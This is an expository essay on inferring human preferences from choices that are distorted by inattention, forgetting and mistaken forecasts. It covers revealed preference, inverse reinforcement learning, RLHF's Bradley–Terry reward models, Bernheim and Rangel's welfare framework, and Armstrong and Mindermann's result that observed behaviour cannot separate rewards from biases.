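# Inferring human preferences from inattentive, forgetful and mis-forecasting choices

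## What choices reveal and how machines learn from them

Preference inference means estimating what people want from what they choose. Economists use it to predict demand and to judge whether a policy leaves people better off. AI researchers use it to give machines goals that nobody has managed to write down. Both usually assume that people choose whatever best satisfies their preferences, apart from some random noise. But people often overlook options, forget things they once knew and expect results that never come. A system that ignores these errors will infer preferences that people do not have.

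### Revealed preference

Suppose a café sells tea and coffee at the same price, and Ana takes the tea. An economist concludes that Ana prefers tea to coffee because she chose it when coffee was also available. Economists call this kind of inference revealed preference. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) gives the strict version for two options, in which a person reveals a preference for x over y by choosing x, and not y, from a set containing only those two. The condition "and not y" excludes people who would be willing to take either.

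According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choices and to drop mental states from the subject. Choices yield a ranking only if they are consistent. The main consistency condition is the weak axiom of revealed preference. If Ana takes tea when coffee is available, she must not take coffee and refuse tea from any other menu that offers both.

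Most economists did not fully adopt Samuelson's programme. An important objection here is that choices can depend on beliefs as well as preferences. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a choice between two sweets may express a plain liking, but a choice of university course depends on what the person believes the course will lead to. Similarly, if Ana took tea at the café because she thought the coffee machine was broken, her order is no evidence about how she ranks the two drinks. Someone who prefers tea and has true beliefs could make the same choice as someone who prefers coffee but has a false belief.

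### Learning a reward from demonstrations and comparisons

Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, uses the example of a self-driving car to explain why people rarely manage to specify a machine's goal directly. The designer would have to state exactly how to trade off distance from other cars, the speed limit and reaching the destination. In reward learning, the system instead uses human behaviour or judgments to estimate a function that scores outcomes, then acts to achieve a high score.

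Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations of behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns a known reward (in chess, 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw). Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe it alongside a closely related method that economists developed independently. The analyst first lists the states a person can be in, the actions available in each, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. The analyst then takes a candidate reward function, works out how someone pursuing it would act, compares that with what the person did, and adjusts the candidate until the match is as close as possible. The largest application Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters.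 It captured how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and recommendations based on it improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, puts a judgment in place of the demonstration. In an early version, which Christiano and colleagues described in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person watched two short clips of a machine's behaviour and said which was better, or that they were equally good, or that there was no comparing them. Developers of language models now do much the same with text. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lay out the standard sequence:

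1. Developers train a language model to imitate good answers that people have written.
2. Raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' verdicts.
3. Developers train the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for straying too far from its starting point.

Learning from comparisons is attractive because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. One pair that Liu and colleagues reproduce answers a question about who the president of South Africa is. The first answer names Jacob Zuma. The second, which the rater preferred, names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political offices change hands. A rater who had forgotten that Zuma left office might well have preferred the first answer, and the reward model would have learned from that label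 in the same way.

### The Boltzmann and Bradley–Terry formulas

To get from choices back to rewards, the analyst needs a rule that says how likely a person is to choose each option, given what the options are worth to them. The usual rule is Boltzmann-rational choice. For an option $a$ in a set $C$, with reward $r(a)$,

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta r(a)}}{\sum_{b \in C} e^{\beta r(b)}}.$$

The person chooses better options more often, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets how much more often. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows without limit they always take the best option. Milli shows that the formula covers both comparisons, where the person chooses from the two items shown, and demonstrations, where they choose from all the courses of action they could have demonstrated, most of which nobody writes down. When actions have later consequences, the whole stream of reward the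 person can expect after taking $a$ replaces $r(a)$.

The exponential form of the Boltzmann formula has two standard justifications. Economists derive it by assuming that each option has some extra appeal that the person feels but the analyst cannot observe, and that this appeal follows a particular bell-like distribution. Milli derives it by assuming that the analyst knows only how far people fall short of the best option on average, in which case the Boltzmann formula is the one that adds no further assumption about how they fall short.

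With only two options and $\beta$ set to 1, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}.$$

With a reward gap of 1, the probability of choosing the better option is $1/(1 + e^{-1}) \approx 1/1.37$, or about 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 0 gives 50%. Analysts use this calculation in reverse to infer rewards from choices. If raters choose one answer over another 73% of the time, the log odds are ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1, so the analyst infers a reward gap of about 1. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probabilities, so comparisons can determine only differences in reward.

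### Why more data cures one kind of error

The Bradley–Terry model already allows for mistakes, in a sense, since people take the worse option 27% of the time when the gap in value is 1. These mistakes fall at random around a true value, so they average out over many choices. The observed share of choices for the better option will typically miss 73% by about four percentage points over 100 choices and by less than half a point over 10,000, so the estimated gap approaches 1 as choices accumulate.

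Now suppose the same person, with the same preference for A over B, fails to notice A on 40% of occasions and takes B each time. A's share falls to 60% of 73%, or 44%. An analyst who fits the Bradley–Terry model to these choices gets a reward gap of about −0.25, which puts B ahead. After 100 choices the margin of error runs from roughly −0.64 to 0.15, so a careful analyst would not yet rank the two. After 10,000 it runs from −0.29 to −0.21, and the analyst becomes confident in the wrong ranking. The choice shares alone cannot reveal the mistake, because a Bradley–Terry model in which B really is better fits them perfectly.

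Lowering $\beta$ doesn't help either. It pulls the predicted shares towards 50%, but no positive value can push the better option below half. And $\beta$ is normally the model's only allowance for human error. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), researchers currently treat it as one fixed number for the overall noisiness of the feedback. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that a person would need a perfect estimate of what every option is worth to choose exactly as the Boltzmann formula prescribes. The formula therefore allows for people who sometimes fail to choose the option they know is better, but not for people who misjudge what the options are worth.

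In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) criticise inverse reinforcement learning using the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value. Xing (2026) argues in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that limited attention also produces structured errors when people compare options, and that more labels cannot correct them.

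Even so, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the standard Bradley–Terry model a useful approximation that often works well. That seems fair when the differences that matter are easy to see. The model is less reliable when they are easy to miss, because the errors then tend to go in the same direction.

### A template for error-prone choice

A better model has to say where the errors come from. One template is enough for the three kinds at issue here: a person picks, from the options they consider, the one with the highest expected utility under beliefs formed from what they remember. In symbols,

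$$\text{choice} = \arg\max_{a \in K} \sum_{o} P(o \mid a, m)\, u(o).$$

Here $K$ is the consideration set, the available options that the person noticed and weighed, and $m$ is what they remember at that moment. $P(o \mid a, m)$ is the probability they give to outcome $o$ if they take option $a$, and $u(o)$ is how much they value that outcome. The analyst wants to infer $u$ but observes only the choice. Evans and colleagues use a similar template, in which a person with possibly false beliefs chooses by the Boltzmann formula over expected utilities. The same random noise can be added to the template above.

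Inattention mostly acts through $K$. For example, someone may stay for years in an expensive prescription-drug plan because they never look at the others. *What do Consumers Consider Before they Choose* points out that economists' choice models generally assume that people consider every available option. On that assumption, this person must either like the plan or hate switching, and a government that moved such people to cheaper plans but let them opt out would achieve nothing, because they would opt out to avoid the bother of changing. When the analysis allows for inattention, moving only the people who would save at least $300 brings large benefits. Inattention can also affect beliefs, when a person notices an option but misses something important about it.

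Forgetting acts through $m$. People forget facts about an option, such as that their last meal at a restaurant made them ill. They also forget whole options when they have to choose from memory rather than from a menu. Neuroscience News' *How Imperfect Memory Causes Poor Choices* reports a study in which 30% of people named McDonald's when asked an open question about their preferred fast food, while only 15% of those who saw a list of restaurants chose it. The difference went to chains such as In-N-Out and Chick-fil-A. If the two groups had similar tastes, about half of the apparent preference for McDonald's came from its being easy to recall.

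Wrong forecasts affect choices through $P$, even when attention and memory work well. In one scenario from Evans and colleagues, a man sets off towards a noodle shop, finds it closed, and eats at a vegetarian café further along. An observer who assumes he knew the shop was closed will conclude that he wanted vegetarian food, and will have to attribute his detour to noise or a fondness for walking. If the man believed the shop was open, the same walk is good evidence that he likes noodles.

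### Objective and perceived choice sets

Inattention, forgetting and mis-forecasting all lead a person to choose from a different set of options than the one in front of them. The objective choice set contains the options that were available and their actual consequences, while the perceived choice set contains the options the person thought they had and the consequences they expected. Inattention and forgetting can remove an option from the perceived set, and any of the three errors can attach the wrong consequences to an option that remains. A false belief can also add an option that does not exist, such as lunch at the closed noodle shop.

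Bernheim and Rangel discuss American visitors to the United Kingdom, who suffer numerous injuries and deaths because they often look only to the left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right. When one such visitor steps in front of a car, the objective set of options is to wait or to walk in front of the car. Revealed preference, applied to that set, implies that the visitor prefers to be run over. The perceived set is to wait or to cross an empty road, and in that set the same step reveals only a wish to get to the other side. Bernheim and Rangel therefore place the mistake in the visitor's understanding of the options, and the choice was sensible given that understanding.

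Someone who turns down a bet at poor odds and then sees it win has had bad luck but made no error, because the consequences that count for an uncertain option are its actual odds. Bernheim and Rangel build this into their definition by describing the options according to the objective information available to the person at the time.

In practice, analysts nearly always put the objective set into the formula. Rawat and Rust note the common assumption, known as rational expectations, that people's beliefs about what follows from their actions match the true probabilities. This is convenient because the analyst can estimate those probabilities from data and treat people's beliefs as known. Milli warns of a similar risk for any feedback in which nobody lists the options, because the analyst has to guess the set and a wrong guess can spoil the inference. For example, Milli treats pressing a robot's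 off switch as a choice to stop the robot rather than let it carry on, and leaving the switch alone as the opposite choice. But a person who was looking out of the window did not choose to let the robot carry on, because stopping it never occurred to them.

One remedy is to work out the perceived set of options and apply revealed preference to that instead. Bernheim and Rangel considered this in 2008 and thought that economics and neuroscience could not do it in most cases. They preferred to discard choices that people made under a misunderstanding, which requires deciding what counts as a misunderstanding.

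### Changes of taste and weakness of will

Some puzzling choices come from a change in circumstances or taste rather than a gap between the two sets. A woman orders a large lunch at noon and refuses the same dish at two o'clock because she is no longer hungry. Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger as part of the circumstances that determine what an option is worth, so an analyst who records it sees no conflict between the two choices. A lasting change of taste, say from sweet wine to dry, alters $u$ itself. In both cases the person can be right about every option on both occasions, and an analyst who "corrected" one of the choices would be erasing a real preference.

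Weakness of will is harder to separate from preference. The smoker in the example from Evans and colleagues knows the cigarettes are there, remembers the health warnings and expects to regret smoking, so pointing out the facts, which would stop the pedestrian at the kerb, would tell the smoker nothing new. Evans and colleagues model such cases by letting people discount delayed rewards steeply at first and then more gently. Such a person takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, and changes their mind when the thirtieth day arrives. Milli also uses a separate model for temptation, in which people may restrict their future options to avoid giving in.

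Weakness of will and mistaken forecasts are sometimes hard to separate. In an example from Evans and colleagues, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. She gives in through weakness of will, but she also failed to forecast her own behaviour. Someone equally weak-willed who foresaw giving in would have taken the longer route that avoids the shop. Addiction may also involve both problems. Bernheim and Rangel cite evidence that repeated drug use disrupts the brain's forecasts of reward whenever familiar cues are present. If so, some of what looks like a failure of will is a mistaken expectation about what the drug will bring.

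## Deciding which preferences count and what counts as a mistake

An analyst who wants to discard choices that rest on a misunderstanding needs a way to recognise them. Stepping in front of a bus is an easy case. Many conflicts between choices look more like an example in Bernheim (2016), *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*. Norman orders lunch a week ahead of a meeting. He asks for a salad if he orders at 1 pm, just after eating, and for a sandwich if he orders at 4 pm, when he is hungry. The meeting and the food are the same either way. Bernheim takes the pattern from a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, in which workers choosing snacks for the following week picked unhealthy ones more often in the late afternoon than after lunch.

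Suppose a system has to learn Norman's tastes from 200 such orders, half from each hour. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all of them estimates a reward gap of zero, which implies that Norman is indifferent, although he had a clear favourite every time. The 1 pm orders alone favour salad, and the 4 pm orders alone favour the sandwich. A model that takes the hour as an input predicts every order correctly, but anyone ordering on Norman's behalf must still decide which hour to enter. More orders or tests of the model's predictions won't settle that, so someone has to decide what the system should infer before fitting anything.

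### The circular definition of a mistake

Norman's true preferences are the obvious thing to infer, but the usual way of defining them is circular. According to Bernheim, most studies implicitly define a mistake as a choice that goes against the person's true preferences, yet they infer those preferences from the choices that are not mistakes. If the analyst assumes that Norman truly prefers salad, his sandwich orders count as mistakes, and once they are removed the remaining orders confirm that he prefers salad. The same method would confirm that he prefers the sandwich if the analyst had assumed that instead.

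Bernheim also imagines an economist who sees that Norman never orders salad and theorises that he prefers it but that habit keeps him from ordering it. No order Norman places could refute this theory. Bernheim would reject it unless there were some setting in which habit no longer stopped Norman and he ordered the salad.

### Recovering preferences from a model of the choice process

One way to avoid this circularity is to model how preferences and errors produce choices, then infer both from the choices. The economists Kőszegi and Rabin do this for the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a fair coin is "due" for tails after a run of heads. Suppose a bet pays $10 on heads, and someone will pay $5 for it at the start but only $4 after three heads in a row. If this person cares only about the average payout, the lower price implies a belief that heads now has a 40% chance. The analyst knows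 the chance is still 50%, and can attribute the lower price to a false belief while keeping $5 as the value of the bet. Bernheim finds the example compelling but narrow, because it requires known odds and money must be worth the same to the person whichever way the coin lands.

Rubinstein and Salant model people who choose from lists, where options near the top have an advantage, as candidates do on a ballot. In Manzini and Mariotti's model, a person first rules out whole categories of options on psychological grounds, then chooses their preferred option from the rest. Someone who accepts either model can use it to calculate preferences from choices.

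The difficulty is that people can agree on such a model and still disagree about which part of it is the preference. Bernheim's example is a person who chooses from a menu $X$ by the rule

$$\max_{x \in X} s(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad u(x) > t(X),$$

where $t(X)$ is a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 4 and the menu is as follows.

| Dish | $s$ | $u$ |
|---|---|---|
| Soup | 2 | 9 |
| Pie | 6 | 5 |
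| Fruit | 8 | 1 |

Fruit falls below the threshold, and pie beats soup on $s$, so the person takes the pie. One economist reads $u$ as utility and $s$ as salience, or how noticeable a dish is. The person then settles for the most noticeable dish that is good enough, but would be best off with soup. Another economist swaps the two labels, so that the person takes the best dish they noticed but would be best off with the fruit they overlooked. The two economists predict the same choice from every menu but would give the person different dishes. In Bernheim's version, a third party then suggests that $s$ and $u$ are both preferences, which the person struggles to reconcile.

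Asking people how satisfied they feel may not settle the argument, because Bernheim expects satisfaction to correlate with both functions, since attractive options also tend to be noticeable. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim, 2008) raises the same objection to how economists treat people who are impatient only when a reward is immediate. Economists usually call the pull of the immediate reward a bias, but the impatient preference could equally be the real one, with worry about the distant future distorting the person's other choices. Bernheim counts six interpretations of the standard model and doubts that brain scans can show which is right, since activity in a brain region is not identifiable as preference or bias from the scan alone.

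That doubt seems less troubling for attention. If a camera shows that the person never looked at the fruit, it is hard to argue that they considered it and rejected it. By 2016 Bernheim himself was recommending eye-tracking as evidence that people miss the lower items on a list.

### Ranking only what choices never contradict

Bernheim and Rangel avoid having to decide which of Norman's two orders should count. They first separate the thing he chooses from the decision frame, a condition of choosing that affects the choice but not the value of what he gets. They test this by imagining that someone else makes the decision. A red car is still red if another person picks it, so colour belongs to the car. The hour at which Norman orders describes him as a chooser, and its meaning changes if another person orders, so it belongs to the frame, unlike his hunger when he eats.

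They then rank $x$ above $y$ only if the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available, under any frame that counts. This is the unambiguous choice relation, $P^*$. If $C(X,f)$ is what the person chooses from menu $X$ under frame $f$, and $G$ is the collection of choices the analyst is willing to learn from, then

$$x\,P^*\,y \iff y \notin C(X,f)\ \text{ for every } (X,f) \in G \text{ with } x \in X.$$

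Add candy to Norman's menu, and suppose he always likes it least.

| Menu | Order after lunch | Order when hungry |
|---|---|---|
| Salad, sandwich | Salad | Sandwich |
| Salad, candy | Salad | Salad |
| Sandwich, candy | Sandwich | Sandwich |
| All three | Salad | Sandwich |

Norman never takes candy when salad or a sandwich is available, so both rank above it. Salad and sandwich are unranked relative to each other, because he sometimes takes each when he could have had the other. This differs from indifference, because if Norman were indifferent, adding a penny to either option would make him prefer it, whereas here the two would remain unranked. Anyone ordering for him can confidently replace candy with a sandwich, but has no grounds for replacing the sandwich with a salad.

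If the analyst discards the hungry orders, the ranking becomes salad, sandwich, candy. If the analyst discards the after-lunch orders instead, it becomes sandwich, salad, candy. As long as every menu still appears under at least one frame, discarding choices can add pairwise rankings but never remove any, because it only removes possible counterexamples. A more complete ranking is therefore not evidence that the analyst discarded the right choices.

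Once the analyst has decided which choices to keep, $P^*$ is the only ranking that meets Bernheim's three requirements for a reasonable ranking: it should contain no cycles, it should place $x$ above $y$ whenever the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available, and it should never place a chosen option below something else on the same menu. The second requirement means that the ranking must include every comparison in $P^*$. The third means that it can include no others, because it allows $x$ to be placed above $y$ only if the person never chose $y$ when $x$ was available. $P^*$ also meets the first requirement, because if it contained a cycle, each option in the cycle would rank below another, and a person offered exactly those options could choose none of them.

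When options are valued in money, the gaps in the ranking become ranges. If Norman would sell two football tickets for $50 under some frames but only for $60 under others, using the tickets is worth between $50 and $60 to him. These ranges can be too wide to help, but they are sometimes narrow even when behaviour varies a lot. Bernheim describes a study he did with Fradkin and Popov on American workplace pensions, where the default contribution rate strongly affects how much employees save. Employees act as if changing the default were extremely costly, and most theories of why they do so imply that the cost would nearly vanish under a different frame. Conclusions about the best default still hardly depend on the frame, because only employees who change their rate bear the cost, and it is low for most of them.

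### Mistakes as misunderstandings

To use $P^*$, the analyst must still decide what goes into $G$. In Bernheim's later framework, the analyst first selects the choices that merit deference, then ranks options by $P^*$. For the selection, he distinguishes direct judgments, about outcomes people care about for their own sake, from indirect judgments, about the means to those outcomes. Psychology gives good reason to doubt some indirect judgments. In Bernheim's view, an analyst who objects to a direct judgment is only disagreeing with the person about what makes a good life.

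In Bernheim's example, Norma picks between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She looked inside both earlier but now misremembers, and takes the yellow box because she thinks it holds bananas. Bernheim calls this characterization failure, meaning that her picture of the options conflicts with information she had. Her choice is a mistake if she would take the red box after looking again, but she may prefer pears to apples anyway, in which case it isn't. This definition avoids circularity because it refers to what Norma believes about the boxes, which an analyst can check, and to what she chooses once she knows better. The analyst also doesn't need a full model of her choice, because he has to establish that she forgot the pears but not that she expected bananas.

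Regret is weaker evidence of a mistake than a statement of what went wrong. If Norma opens the box and says she wishes she had taken the apples, she may have forgotten the pears or changed her mind. If she says "I forgot there were pears in this box," the analyst knows that she forgot.

Forgetting fits the definition most easily, and a person can forget a relevant fact as well as an option. In another of Bernheim's examples, Norma has just taken a physics test and will pay $60 for a security that pays $100 if she passes. When asked, she recalls passing 70% of her science tests, but she actually passed 90%. After a reminder, she will pay $80. If further questions turn up no other error, only the $80 valuation counts, and refusing the security at $70 would have cost her $10. The analyst can reach this conclusion without knowing her actual chance of passing.

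Inattention counts as a mistake when a person has left something out of the decision. Someone who stops reading halfway down a list, for example, is choosing from only part of it. If the order of options affects choices from long lists but not from pairs, the analyst can rely on the choices between pairs without working out exactly how people read. But a change in behaviour when information becomes more prominent does not prove that people had missed it. Chetty, Looney and Kroft found that shoppers buy less when the shelf price includes sales tax than when the tax is added at the till, and they treated purchases in the second case as mistakes. Bernheim objects that shoppers leaving the store knew about the tax. They may not have thought of it at the shelf, in which case they misunderstood what they would pay. Or the posted tax may have made them dwell on giving money to the government, which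 would change how they weigh the purchase without correcting any error.

A wrong forecast counts as a mistake if the person misread what they could have known. In the coin example, Bernheim would repeat the bets but rename the two sides each round, so the person can't tell which outcome is "due", and would keep the prices from those rounds. If the man who walked to the closed noodle shop had no way of knowing it was closed, his choice was not a mistake under this definition, and the analyst can keep it as evidence of his preferences.

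The orders Norman places when hungry are a mistake only if hunger misled him about the lunch, for example by making him assume that he would be as hungry at the meeting as he was at 4 pm (projection bias). Being full at 1 pm could instead make him underestimate how hungry he will be. An analyst could ask him at both hours how hungry he expects to be, compare his answers with how hungry he is on the day, and see whether he changes his order after learning of any error. If his forecasts are accurate at both hours, and hunger just makes him care more about taste than health, neither order is a mistake, and the analyst has to leave the salad and the sandwich unranked.

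The same goes for much of what people call weakness of will. Economists often side with the patient self that plans ahead. Bernheim accepts that addiction is a special case, with its own evidence of misjudgment. But he suspects that the general habit of siding with the patient self reflects "successful workaholics believing that everyone else ought to be more like them".

### Measuring how people feel

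The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and others propose experienced utility as a target that does not depend on choices. It is how good or bad an outcome feels to the person who lives through it. If researchers could measure it, a mistake would be a choice whose outcome feels worse than an available alternative would have. Researchers can try to measure it by messaging people at intervals through the day and asking how they feel.

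Bernheim argues that the answers can't carry this much weight, because people have to decide for themselves what the numbers mean. Suppose they use the middle of a seven-point scale for whatever level of well-being is normal in their circumstances. Then the report is

$$h = 4 + u - \bar{u},$$

where $u$ is well-being and $\bar{u}$ is its expected level. If everyone's life improves, $u$ and $\bar{u}$ rise together and the average report stays at 4. That could explain why reported happiness has not risen with incomes over time, without implying that growth does people no good. People with colostomies report being about as happy as everyone else, yet many would pay large sums to reverse the operation. Even perfect readings of each moment would not show how to weigh a bad week against a good year.

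Measuring well-being by feelings can also leave out things that people care about. Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, describe a man who pays a $100 tax for flood relief. He would gladly have given the money, but he never hears of the flood and assumes the government is wasting it. The tax makes him feel worse, even though it furthers what he wants for the world. Bernheim and Taubinsky suggest letting his own preferences determine how much his feelings and his wishes for the world should each count.

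Bernheim does see a use for reports of well-being in predicting what people would choose if they understood the options. If house-hunters misjudge how a long commute will feel, reports from people who already commute can help estimate what the house-hunters would choose with better forecasts. The reports seem better suited to this more modest use.

### The objection that there is nothing to recover

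In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden defends an objection to most of this work that he first developed with Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux. They argue that economists who correct choices for error picture a person as an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that causes poor attention, faulty memory and weak self-control. Correcting for the shell's effects should then reveal the agent's preferences. But they object that nobody has explained what reasoning would give the agent consistent preferences.

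"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" gives the example of Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. Even if Joe had perfect information, attention, memory and self-control, and knew exactly how the cake would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it, this would not determine how much weight he should give to health relative to enjoyment. If Joe's reasons leave that open, he can keep taking whichever is more prominent without making an error, and an economist who says he has a hidden preference for fruit has invented that preference.

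Bernheim agrees with much of this. He thinks people often construct a judgment only when they have to make one, and that the weight they give each aspect of a choice depends on what the circumstances make salient. He calls "true preferences" a fiction. According to Sugden, Bernheim replies that his own method corrects only errors of fact or logic and leaves direct judgments alone. In Joe's case, the method doesn't rank cake and fruit.

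Sugden accepts that $P^*$ involves no inner agent, and concedes that there may be no objection to discarding Norma's choice of box. The dispute is over harder cases, such as an experiment on compound interest by Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi. In a simplified version, one asset is $10 growing at 6% a day for 15 days and the other pays $24 in 15 days. They are effectively the same asset, since $10 × 1.06^{15}$ is about $23.97. If someone values them differently and fails a test on compound interest, the researchers trust the valuation of the $24 version. Sugden replies that growth rates and final sums are like two languages, neither more correct than the other, and that failing a test of financial mathematics does not show that someone's everyday decisions are wrong.

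Bernheim's argument seems stronger here. The buyer will receive $24, and a buyer who cannot work that out from the growth rate is missing a fact about the asset. Bernheim has also suggested checking whether people would pay to learn the final sum when they know only the rate, but pay nothing to learn the rate when they know the sum. The objection is much stronger against correcting Joe, who is not missing any fact. Most of the errors that matter for inattention, forgetting and forecasting resemble Norma's box more than Joe's cake, but an analyst has to show this case by case.

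### Deliberative reward

Machine-learning researchers have mostly assumed that there is a target to infer. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* states the usual premise that people have a latent reward function behind their ratings, or at least that this is a reasonable modelling assumption. Xing defines the target more explicitly as deliberative reward, which is the evaluation that the principal (the party whose goals the system should serve) wants the rater to apply after processing all the relevant information under the intended criterion.

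Like Bernheim's informed choice, deliberative reward excludes judgments that people made without seeing what mattered. A rater who prefers a fluent answer because they missed a factual error in it has made a mistake under both definitions. The definitions differ when the rater understands everything and still disagrees with the principal. Xing gives the example of a systematic preference for concise answers or familiar formats, which a Bradley–Terry model would include in its scores even though it is not deliberative reward. If the rater knows what a shorter answer omits and still prefers it, Bernheim would count that as a direct judgment and respect it.

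Deliberative reward also gives every answer a single number, so any two answers are either ranked or exactly tied. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that human preferences are complete enough for this. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values that they cannot always put on one scale, and that learning a reward function suits only narrow tasks where people are willing to use one scale. One alternative they list is to give each option a range of utilities. Norman's salad might be worth $7 to $9, his sandwich $6 to $10 and his candy $1 to $2, which puts candy last and leaves the other two unranked.

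For many rating tasks, Xing's target is the sensible one. A developer who asks raters to judge whether answers are accurate has set the criterion, so a rater's fondness for brevity shouldn't count. The target fits less well when the system is supposed to serve the person whose choices it learns from. A system that orders Norman's lunch has only Norman's own criterion to go by, and if it must give each dish a single score, it will produce a ranking of salad and sandwich that he never supplied.

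## Why observed choices alone do not separate preferences from mistakes

Suppose a café lists its drinks on a board in an order that changes from day to day. When the board reads tea, coffee, juice, Ana orders tea. When it reads juice, coffee, tea, she orders coffee. A natural explanation is that she likes tea best but doesn't read as far as the third line, in which case a machine that orders for her should always bring tea. Other explanations fit her orders equally well but would have the machine bring something else. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows that this problem remains even if an observer knows what a person would do in every possible situation.

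### Behaviour as a planner applied to a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by two components. The reward $R$ gives a number to each action in each situation. The planner $p$ turns a reward into behaviour, and it includes every bias, lapse of memory and false belief that affects what the person does. The resulting behaviour is a policy $\pi$, which specifies the person's action in each situation. A planner and a reward are compatible with the policy if

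$$p(R) = \pi.$$

The observer knows $\pi$ and wants to find $R$. Ana's policy has only two entries, and at least four pairs are compatible with it.

| Pair | Reward for tea, coffee, juice when tea is listed first | Reward for tea, coffee, juice when tea is listed last | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattentive | 1, 0.5, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0 | Take the best drink on the top two lines |
| Rational | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | Take the drink with the highest reward |
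| Anti-rational | −1, 0, 0 | 0, −1, 0 | Take the drink with the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | Take tea when it is first and coffee when tea is last, whatever the rewards |

An observer can build the rational, anti-rational and indifferent pairs for any policy. The rational pair gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. The anti-rational pair reverses the sign of every reward and has the planner seek the lowest reward. In the indifferent pair, the planner ignores the reward, which can therefore be zero everywhere.

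These pairs predict the same orders from Ana but imply different choices about what to bring her when tea is listed last. A machine would bring tea if it used the inattentive pair, coffee if it used the rational pair, and anything except coffee if it used the anti-rational pair. The indifferent pair would give it no reason to bring one drink over another. Reversing the signs in the inattentive pair also leaves the predicted orders unchanged. If tea is worth −1, coffee −0.5 and juice 0, and Ana takes the worst drink on the top two lines, she still orders tea from one board and coffee from the other. A machine using this reversed pair would bring her juice.

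The indifferent planner is enough to prove the general theorem that, for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. This holds because a planner can ignore the reward. Even a complete record of someone's behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward.

### Why watching for longer does not help

Some known ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are mild. For example, doubling every reward does not change which option is best. A more serious ambiguity arises when actions have later consequences. Rawat and Rust point out that an analyst can fit any behaviour perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This does no harm in a one-off choice between two drinks, because it gives the same reward gap as the Bradley–Terry model. But if a driver nearly always fills up before a long trip, the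 formula gives a high reward to visiting petrol stations, and a machine that used it would keep sending the driver there after they bought an electric car.

Watching people in different circumstances can solve the driver's case. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments are enough to determine rewards up to a constant, provided that actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. But such proofs rest on the assumption that the person plans well in both environments, and Ana's planning is in doubt. Watching her on more boards would only add entries to her policy, and the observer could build the same pairs for the longer policy.

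A machine that has to act on this evidence can't guarantee a good result. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues which implies that, whatever the machine does, there is some reward under which it loses at least half the largest possible loss. If it chooses between two drinks with rewards from −1 to 1, the largest possible loss is 2, and tossing a coin can lose 1 on average. With only Ana's orders to go on, the machine can't guarantee anything better than the coin toss. This is a worst case, and such a large loss may be unlikely.

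Getting most of the reward right may not be enough either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that controls two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. A learned reward could match the first three values exactly but give the crash a 1, and a system that maximised it would crash the trains. This too proves that a bad case exists but does not estimate how often training would produce one.

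### Why simpler explanations do not win

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that scientists' usual preference for simpler explanations, known as Occam's razor, doesn't identify the right pair. This holds even though the rational pair looks contrived, since it implies that Ana's taste for tea depends on where the café lists it. Its table of rewards would need an entry for each of the six orders in which three drinks can appear, while the inattentive pair needs only one ranking and one rule.

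They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The rational pair is simple by this measure because its reward can be a program instead of a table. The program predicts Ana's order, then gives 1 to that drink and 0 to the others. Suppose the shortest program that predicts her takes 10,000 bits and the extra instructions take 50. The rational pair then takes about 10,050 bits. No compatible pair can be much shorter than 10,000 bits, because applying its planner to its reward also predicts Ana. Even if the shortest way to predict her is to model her as inattentive, the rational pair can include that model in its reward.

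The anti-rational and indifferent pairs are nearly as short, for the same reason. Reversing the signs of any planner and its reward also takes very little code, so a preference for simple explanations hardly helps to distinguish what a person wants from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann also find that the indifferent pair does about as well as any other on measures that count a program's running time.

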